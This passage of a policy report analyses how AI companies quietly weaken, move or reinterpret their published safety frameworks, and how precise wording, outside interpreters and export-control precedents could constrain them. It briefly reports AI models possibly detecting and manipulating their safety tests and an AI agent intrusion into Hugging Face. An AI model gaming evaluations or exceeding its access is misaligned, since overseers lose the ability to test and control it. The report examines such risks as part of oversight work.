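- Announced: Meta's 2026 change log states that its response to a "high" risk went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Partly announced: Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction.
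- Undisclosed: in 2023 OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Its 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentions the difference.

### How firm are the codes?

A Claude model from Anthropic produced the first set of codes for 710 commitments. Zhu checked 244 of these individually, then ran the model three more times from scratch. For 249 commitments, at least one new run differed from the existing codes, so Zhu reread all of those against the original texts. Fresh copies of the model also recoded those 249 without access to the earlier codes. That left 92 commitments in dispute, and Zhu changed the codes on 37.

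This work moved many changes from "undisclosed" to "partly announced". The share that companies had not disclosed at all fell from 53 to 30 per cent, but the share they had not clearly announced fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The 30 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on whether vague summaries count as disclosure.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments as a further check. On the 33 that required the three-way choice, they agreed with Zhu 76 per cent of the time, which falls short of the usual statistical standard for even tentative conclusions. They agreed 94 per cent of the time on the simpler question of whether the company had mentioned the change. Zhu was the only human coder, and every model came from one of the companies under study.

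### What the counts show

Companies gave some account of eight of the twelve traced revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of these changes, partly announced 134 and did not disclose 118 (30 per cent). A reader of their accounts could not have properly identified the 64 per cent that were partly announced or not disclosed.

| Company | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Undisclosed | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
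|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2 revisions) | 165 | 63 | 63 | 39 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI (1) | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 59 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta (1) | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft (1) | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver (1) | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI (4) | 88 | No account | No account | No account | 43 | 23 | 22 |

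The rates leave out xAI because it gave no account to check. Counting its 88 changes as undisclosed would raise the two figures to about 43 and 71 per cent. Including Anthropic's marked-up revisions would lower them, though probably not by much, since the one Zhu traced contained only five material changes.

The figures also depend on the unit of counting. If a company changes all six commitments in a section and announces only one of the changes, a count by commitment includes five unannounced changes, but a count by section treats the whole section as announced. When Zhu counted by section, the figures fell to 20 and 49 per cent.

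Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or moved one. Zhu coded changes that were stricter in one respect and looser in another as weakenings, and without those mixed cases the share is 70 per cent. The calculation also omits 173 new commitments. If each of these counted as a tightening, only 48 per cent of all changes would be in the looser direction. Companies have mostly loosened their existing promises while adding others, as Meta did on a large scale in 2026. Counting the changes does not establish whether the additions make up for the losses, because it gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to pause.

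Companies also failed to announce 70 per cent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Almost all of this difference comes from vague announcements, because companies left out similar shares of each altogether (33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings). The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings, two of them OpenAI's. Zhu does not conclude that companies meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may be most enthusiastic about the new measures.

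Since January 2026 a Californian law has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a framework. Companies failed to clearly announce 60 per cent of changes in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show much about the law's effect, but there is no sign yet that it has made companies' accounts of their changes more complete.

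### Changes that were easy to miss

One of the undisclosed changes was to Anthropic's promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. From October 2024, the company no longer had to pause in that case, but would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision. A narrower promise to pause training remained until version 3.0, but Anthropic had weakened the general promise 16 months before the rewrite that drew public attention.

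By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. The new file dropped the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered a model that equals the best available without surpassing it. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could have documents with different commitments. Zhu found nine such replacements across the companies, but only Meta's altered any commitments.

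Some promises that seem to have been dropped have moved to another document. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed a plan for independent security audits and expert attacks on its own defences. A related promise of regular testing and independent review appears in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document first issued in December 2025. Anthropic did not connect the two in its account of the rewrite. It has also withdrawn the first three versions of the framework from the site that hosts it, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes between them.

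Zhu found eight moves of this kind and grouped them with the weakenings, which is debatable because a promise moved into a document written with regulators in mind could end up binding the company more firmly. Excluding the eight leaves the 75 per cent figure unchanged. However, the search covered only published companion documents, so a company may have kept a practice in an internal manual after deleting it from the public text.

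### How much did the frameworks promise to begin with?

Zhu draws on an earlier assessment that scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and were grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

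The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, since the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. But the gap between 18 and 54 per cent shows that companies could promise much more by copying each other's commitments.

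These scores describe Anthropic's policy before version 3.0. They depend on the wording of published policies, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one with a detailed document. The researchers' organisation had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Two companies revised their texts during the assessment. In February 2025 xAI's draft committed it to have outsiders test its safeguards and, in some cases, to notify law enforcement immediately. By August xAI had removed the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. It has since loosened its numerical limit on lying too. Until June 2026 it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. The current text refers to criteria for acceptable risk but does not give that number.

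Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, was vaguer than version 2.0 in several places:

- A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new text refers to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- A promise to update its safety arguments became a statement that it may do so "if deemed necessary".
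- Three named councils became an "appropriate governance function".

Revisions can also strengthen commitments, however. In the next revision, in April 2026, Zhu counted ten commitments that Google DeepMind strengthened and six that it weakened.

### The 2023 promises as a baseline

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had acted on their promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

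The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 23 in another. They also give two different scores for Palantir, zero and 100 per cent, and the gap between the averages is about what that difference would produce.

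Some of the high scores mean little. The average score for watermarking was 92 per cent partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step on a vague promise such as "protecting children", even if the company did other things that worked against the promise. They did not compare companies' conduct before and after signing, so the scores are not evidence that the commitments changed anything.

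The scope of the commitments also differed between signatories. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold a model had to exceed from the "current industry frontier" to the company's own best model. The commitments could therefore cover a weaker developer's model that was far behind the leaders, but not a strong developer's second-best model.

Since the end of 2024, more companies have published safety frameworks, and California and the European Union have begun to ask for some of the reporting that used to be voluntary. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must send regulators each framework update within five business days. But as reporting duties have grown, several leading companies have promised less about when they would stop.

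### Four weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies. The grades come from seven outside experts in AI research and governance, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. The experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

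No company received a grade above C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The index's table gives OpenAI a C, but its text gives it a C+. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind than for the other three. Anthropic openly withdrew its promise, OpenAI added its competitor clause, and Meta now allows the release of some models it would once have held back. In the passages Zhu quotes, Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer and allowed itself to weigh its risks against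 those its rivals already pose. These changes loosen its commitments but do not amount to dropping a pledge to pause.

Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panellists share its concerns. Two of the institute's indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their models openly and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

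These are good reasons to treat the grades as the judgement of a worried panel. They matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

### From published text to conduct

Comparing texts shows which promises a company has dropped, but the company may keep doing what it had promised, as Anthropic's recent pause in general releases showed. Comparing texts also doesn't show whether the company keeps the promises that remain. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues point out that a company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret.

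The institute's survey gives some rare evidence of what companies do. OpenAI indicated that external testing of models used inside the company was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". This answer was self-reported, and four of the nine companies did not respond to the survey.

Reinterpretation is even harder to detect by comparing versions of a policy, because the wording stays the same. Such a comparison would have shown no change when Anthropic made its doubtful judgement about Claude Opus 4.6.

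## What would make AI commitments and chip controls harder to reinterpret?

A company can reinterpret its own promise without changing the text, so the best time to prevent this is when the promise is being written. The supplier regimes offer several methods, including agreed measurements and early notice of exceptions. How well each would work for AI depends on how closely a company's promise resembles a government's.

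### How far the comparison holds

An AI company can amend its own framework alone, so it has less need than a government to reinterpret the text. Precise wording also does little good if the board can delete it a month later. The comparison with control regimes works best for joint promises, such as the Seoul commitments, and for the judgements a company makes between amendments, such as Anthropic's judgement about Claude Opus 4.6.

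Export guidelines restrain sales to other countries, and a reactor or a large missile order is hard to hide for long. A safety framework covers what a company does with its own models, much of which happens internally. Outsiders can test a released model, but they learn about a model in internal use only if the company tells them or gives them access. Outside access therefore matters more for AI companies than it did for nuclear suppliers.

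Companies' frameworks have the advantage of being public. Anyone can quote OpenAI's promises back to it, whereas China's 2004 declaration about Chashma was confidential. But some newer AI arrangements are secret too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that leading companies had agreed to a voluntary framework under which the US government reviews frontier models, and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

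AI rules also go out of date faster. The missile regime has kept its 500 kg payload and 300 km range thresholds since 1987, while the United States replaced its first limits on AI chips after one year.

Finally, courts could realistically act as outside interpreters of the rules for companies, which they cannot do for governments under supplier guidelines. No judge could have told Russia what "essential for safe operation" meant. But OpenAI faces a class action over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs cite California's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

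### Fixing the tests in advance

The missile regime ended the argument over cruise missile range by fixing the flight profile that exporters must use to calculate it. AI companies could similarly fix how their models are tested, but most of their thresholds still depend on the company's judgement.

Anthropic's policy, for example, treats its threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine" that one of two things is true. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The word "plausibly" favours caution, because Anthropic does not have to prove that automation caused the speed-up. But Anthropic chooses how to measure progress and what counts as the normal pace. If it scores progress at 26 points a year, the pace has at least doubled from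 a baseline of 12 points but not from a baseline of 14.

A company could close much of this gap by writing down, before it tests a model, the tasks, the number of attempts, the methods for drawing out the model's full ability, the pass mark, and how it will treat an unclear result. The last is the most important, because it determines whether a model passes when the result is in doubt.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and a model that can solve 60 per cent of such tasks counts as dangerous. The company promises to treat the threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out with 95 per cent confidence. A standard approximation for the highest plausible success rate is:

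p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of tasks the model solved and n is the number of tasks.

| Tasks in the test | Tasks solved | Highest plausible success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 (54%) | about 66% | Treated as crossed |
| 50 | 24 (48%) | just under 60% | Cleared |
| 200 | 108 (54%) | just under 60% | Cleared |

A model that solves 54 per cent of the tasks fails the short test but passes the long one. This rule therefore gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly, whereas a rule that asks whether a model has definitely crossed the line gives it a reason to run a short, inconclusive test. Under the first rule, Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4.6 would have counted as a crossing.

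Anthropic objects that AI is moving too fast for this, and writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It concedes the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The objection is convincing for a policy meant to last several years, but much less so for a single model. A company could settle the tests for each model before training ends, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see the results.

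A fixed test can still turn out to be a bad one, and the better tests that Anthropic substituted in 2024 may have improved safety. When it changes a test, the company could run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results. Published tasks can also leak into training data, so the company may have to deposit them with an outside reviewer and publish only the pass marks. Even then, the test may mislead. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

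### Recording changes and rulings

Anthropic's dated versions and change log are a precedent within the industry. But companies choose what to include in such accounts, and Zhu found that companies omitted or only partly described most of their changes.

A better account would list every changed commitment in a table with the old wording, the new wording, the reason and a label of "stricter", "looser" or "moved to another document". The revisions that Zhu compared averaged 49 material changes each, so a company that has already written the new text would need a few days to make such a table. Looser commitments could take effect 30 days after publication, so that outsiders can object first, and stricter ones could take effect immediately.

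A list of amendments would not reveal reinterpretations, because they leave the text unchanged. To make them visible, a company would have to publish its rulings on what its policy means. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already makes such rulings, and GovAI notes that a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. The same reviewer could check the rulings and publish a summary that leaves out security details.

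Officials could avoid this duty by settling questions in conversation, just as some governments informally discouraged export applications, so the reviewer would need to interview staff as well as read the file.

### Notice before using an exception

The duty to give notice let other nuclear suppliers object to the Tarapur fuel sale in advance. Under an equivalent duty, an AI company would have to notify the other signatories before it used a competitor clause or declared a threshold inapplicable. It would tell them which model and which safeguard the change affects, and send them the evidence.

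Neither the Seoul commitments nor the September 2026 accord contains such a duty, and adding one would create problems. A month is a long time to hold back a product in this industry, and the notice would warn rivals of a release. Competition authorities might also suspect collusion if rival companies discussed when to withhold products. Companies could reduce the last two problems by sending the notice to a neutral body, which would pass on only what the others need to know.

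Notice would work best if signatories could check one another's claims. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Without checks like these, a company that wants to use a competitor clause has to guess how well its rival protects its models.

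### An outside body to interpret the text

No supplier regime ever set up an outside body to interpret its rules, but in its policy Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments set up such a system.

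OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now trying to create such a body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

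The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify auditors. A less publicised task is the most relevant here. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, the authority would also spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. That would make it the first organisation responsible for interpreting those commitments for all signatories.

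The companies modeled the AI authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Most firms that sell securities to the American public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI authority would have no such oversight, and its founders have not said what enforcement powers it would have. A company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models, which a broker expelled from FINRA cannot easily do.

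Its membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear the founders would write standards that keep out competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, doubted that such organisations solve governance problems, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them mainly to respond to public concern.

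Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a body like FINRA would depend on its design. For interpretation, four choices matter most:

- Outsiders, and not only members, could ask for a ruling.
- The body would publish each ruling with its reasons.
- A member would have to follow the ruling or announce publicly that it will not.
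- People whom the founding companies cannot remove would make the rulings.

An authoritative interpreter can also loosen a rule. If it ruled that a model counts as safe whenever it adds little to existing dangers, every member could rely on that ruling, and no other member could call its conduct a breach. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India had a similar effect on nuclear sales.

### Redrafting OpenAI's competitor clause

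The competitor clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good test of what careful drafting can do, because it is already more demanding than most. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out.

The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

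A tighter version might read as follows:

> Under this framework, OpenAI may suspend a required safeguard only if (1) another developer has sold access to a system, or published its weights, and the system reaches OpenAI's danger threshold on the tests in Annex A; (2) an accredited evaluator has examined that system and found that it lacks a safeguard listed in Annex B (a lack of information does not count as a finding); (3) OpenAI sent the finding to the other signatories, and published the proposed change, at least 30 days before the suspension; and (4) the evaluator agrees that OpenAI's model will still have the minimum safeguards in Annex C, whatever other developers do. Each suspension covers one named safeguard on one named model and ends after 90 days.

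The table compares this redraft with the wording of OpenAI's announcement of the clause.

| OpenAI's wording | A looser reading that fits it | Effect of the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| "releases" | A limited preview or a leak counts | Closed |
| "high-risk" | OpenAI judges a rival's system by reputation | Closed if the evaluator can test the system |
| "comparable safeguards" | A different method counts as a missing safeguard | Narrowed, since the evaluator still has to judge quality |
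| "rigorously confirm" | OpenAI's own staff confirm it | Closed |
| "adjust our requirements" | The change is permanent and covers many models | Closed |
| "overall risk" | One more unsafe model adds little to the danger | Closed by the minimum in Annex C |
| "more protective" | Slightly better than the least careful rival is enough | Closed by the minimum in Annex C |

The last two rows matter most. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on an imaginary scale from 0 to 10, and a rival's score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The test of overall risk might stop this, but it becomes easier to pass as the world gets more dangerous, because each additional model makes a smaller difference. With a fixed minimum of 6, OpenAI's safeguards could fall from 8 to 6 and no further.

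Under the new wording, OpenAI could still avoid its commitment in several ways. It could amend or delete the clause, or replace the tests in Annex A with easier ones. It could also decide that its own model is below the danger threshold, and so never need the clause. France did much the same when it classified the Black Shaheen outside Category I. Fixed tests would make this harder, but the redraft lets OpenAI change them.

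OpenAI would also have good reasons to refuse. A rival has little incentive to let an evaluator examine its system, and if it declined, OpenAI couldn't use the clause even when the rival really was careless. Having a rule that works when the evidence is unclear means accepting this drawback, and a company under commercial pressure might prefer to have no clause and keep its freedom to amend.

### What laws and promises already require

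Some of these remedies already exist in law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to justify changes to their frameworks and to comply with what they publish. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but the law lets a court decide what a company's framework means.

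The company still writes the framework, and may be able to choose which of its documents the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI 2026), to comply with California's law and the EU AI Act. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the legal duties apply only to the new document, OpenAI could loosen the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, without having to justify the change to California.

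New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU has come closest to having an outside body interpret AI companies' commitments. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Signatories of the code still set their own levels of acceptable risk, but the Commission can question how they apply those levels, and the EU's courts can settle disputes.

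President Trump's June executive order, however, can't be used to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A bipartisan House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work, and OpenAI supports it. But according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse on AI legislation at the end of September.

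The September accord now at least has dates attached. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that its six signers had agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

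The wording of the audit promise also limits what an audit can find. Under the accord, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A filter designed to stop 60 per cent of dangerous requests passes if it stops 60 per cent. An auditor could therefore report that every control works while the public remains badly protected. Signers could fix this by also asking auditors whether the controls are adequate. They have an opportunity to do so because they are due to hire the auditors a month before they finish the standards.

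| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who decides what the text means |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company first, then possibly a court |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | The company first, then possibly a court |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines available | The Commission and the EU's courts |
| September accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December | Each company |
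| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Possibly the authority, with unknown powers |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Not settled |

Outside evaluators need power over companies as well as access to them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the right outsiders, and a requirement that companies fix the problems. Otherwise, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

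### A published agreement on chips

The remedies for chip controls are closer to those for the supplier regimes, because the parties are governments. The most useful step would be for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to publish a common text. Without revealing intelligence or naming companies, a page or two could state what the controls are for, which machines, services and finished chips they cover, and when a government may make an exception.

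A rule with this wording would have settled the argument over H200 sales to China: "No member will license finished chips above the shared limit to a country while asking other members to withhold from that country the machines that make such chips." Washington could still have approved the sales, but only by amending or breaking the rule.

Publishing a text that names China would invite retaliation against the smaller members, and the Dutch and Japanese governments preferred not to publish the 2023 understanding. They could instead define the restricted countries by a criterion, such as being under an arms embargo, as the American rules do. But members' embargoes differ in scope, and a government that wanted to sell could exploit the difference, so an agreed list of countries would be harder to reinterpret.

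#### Shared measures of performance

Members would also need to measure chips the same way. The lesson of the Black Shaheen is to measure a product's maximum capability, however the seller has configured it. If a manufacturer uses software to limit a chip to 20,000 TPP, the American measure of processing performance, but the hardware can reach 30,000, the chip should count as 30,000. The text should also cover memory bandwidth and the number of chips a buyer can link together, since a seller could otherwise improve whatever members leave out.

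A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve, which builds pressure to reinterpret it. Members could instead tie the limit to the best chip on the market. The table uses a hypothetical best chip that starts at 100,000 TPP and improves by 50% each year.

| Year | Best chip (TPP) | Fixed limit | Fixed limit as a share of the best | Limit tied to 21% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
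| 0 | 100,000 | 21,000 | 21% | 21,000 |
| 1 | 150,000 | 21,000 | 14% | 31,500 |
| 2 | 225,000 | 21,000 | 9% | 47,250 |

The moving limit would need no yearly negotiation, but within two years it would more than double the power of the chips China could buy. Members who want to keep a constant lead might accept that, but members who fear a particular military use would not, because a chip powerful enough for that use is still powerful enough after better ones appear. The choice between the two limits depends on the purpose of the controls, which is another reason to publish that purpose.

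#### Refusals and relaxations

Members should notify each other of refusals within days and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. A chip agreement could close the gap in the Australia Group's version of this rule by applying it to the buyer's whole corporate group. If Japan refused to sell an etching machine to a Chinese chipmaker, the United States would have to consult Japan before licensing a similar machine for the chipmaker's subsidiary. The rule should also cover spare parts and servicing.

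The no-undercut rule would be useful for chipmaking machines, because companies in several countries compete to sell them. It would do much less for finished AI chips, since American companies design most of the advanced ones. When Washington approved the H200, it reversed its own earlier policy but did not undercut another country's refusal.

For finished chips, the allies need notice before a member relaxes its controls. Each member could promise 60 days' warning before it loosens its licensing standard for any item that other members help keep from the same country. The Dutch and Japanese governments could then object, or reconsider their own restrictions on chipmaking machines, before the first shipment.

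The United States would probably resist, because it would lose some freedom to use chip licences in trade talks, as it did with H20 licences in 2025. The Netherlands and Japan could offer tighter limits on servicing machines already in China in return for the duty to give notice, but they could not expect a veto. Washington has long wanted these limits, and its own rules cannot fully reach such servicing. If passed, a bill such as the GAIN AI Act would restrain the Commerce Department more firmly, but Congress could repeal it without asking any ally.

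### Does stricter wording produce weaker promises?

The main objection is that companies and governments will not sign strict texts, or will sign only after weakening them. There is some evidence for this. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, complaining that it went beyond the AI Act. General principles seem to attract signatories more easily. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that companies including Microsoft, which did not sign the September accord, have just agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development" after two months of talks.

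Laws like SB 53 add to the problem because a company that can be penalized for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it, or to use words such as "may" and "where appropriate". This incentive is stronger when courts can enforce the text more reliably.

In its analysis of Anthropic's rewrite, GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice. If Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and then used the exception for careless rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

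How precise a promise is and how much it demands are separate matters. "We will keep risks acceptable" is vague but demands a great deal, while "we will publish our test results within 30 days" is precise but demands little. Suppose a vague promise covers ten safeguards and the company keeps each of them 40 per cent of the time. The public gets four on average. If a precise promise covers only five but the company keeps each 90 per cent of the time, the public gets 4.5. If the precise promise covers only four, the public gets 3.6, which is less than under the vague promise. Greater precision therefore justifies some loss of ambition, but only up to a point, and in practice nobody knows the two percentages.

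Companies could make some precise promises without giving up much. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would require a company to pause while its rivals continue, so the competitive argument against pausing hardly applies.

Losing signatories also matters less where a law applies to everyone. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. No comparable federal law covers companies that stay out of the American accord, so a strict voluntary text there might bind only the developers that were already careful. That is a reason to keep the voluntary text modest and precise while Congress is deadlocked, and to put firmer duties into laws that companies cannot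 amend.
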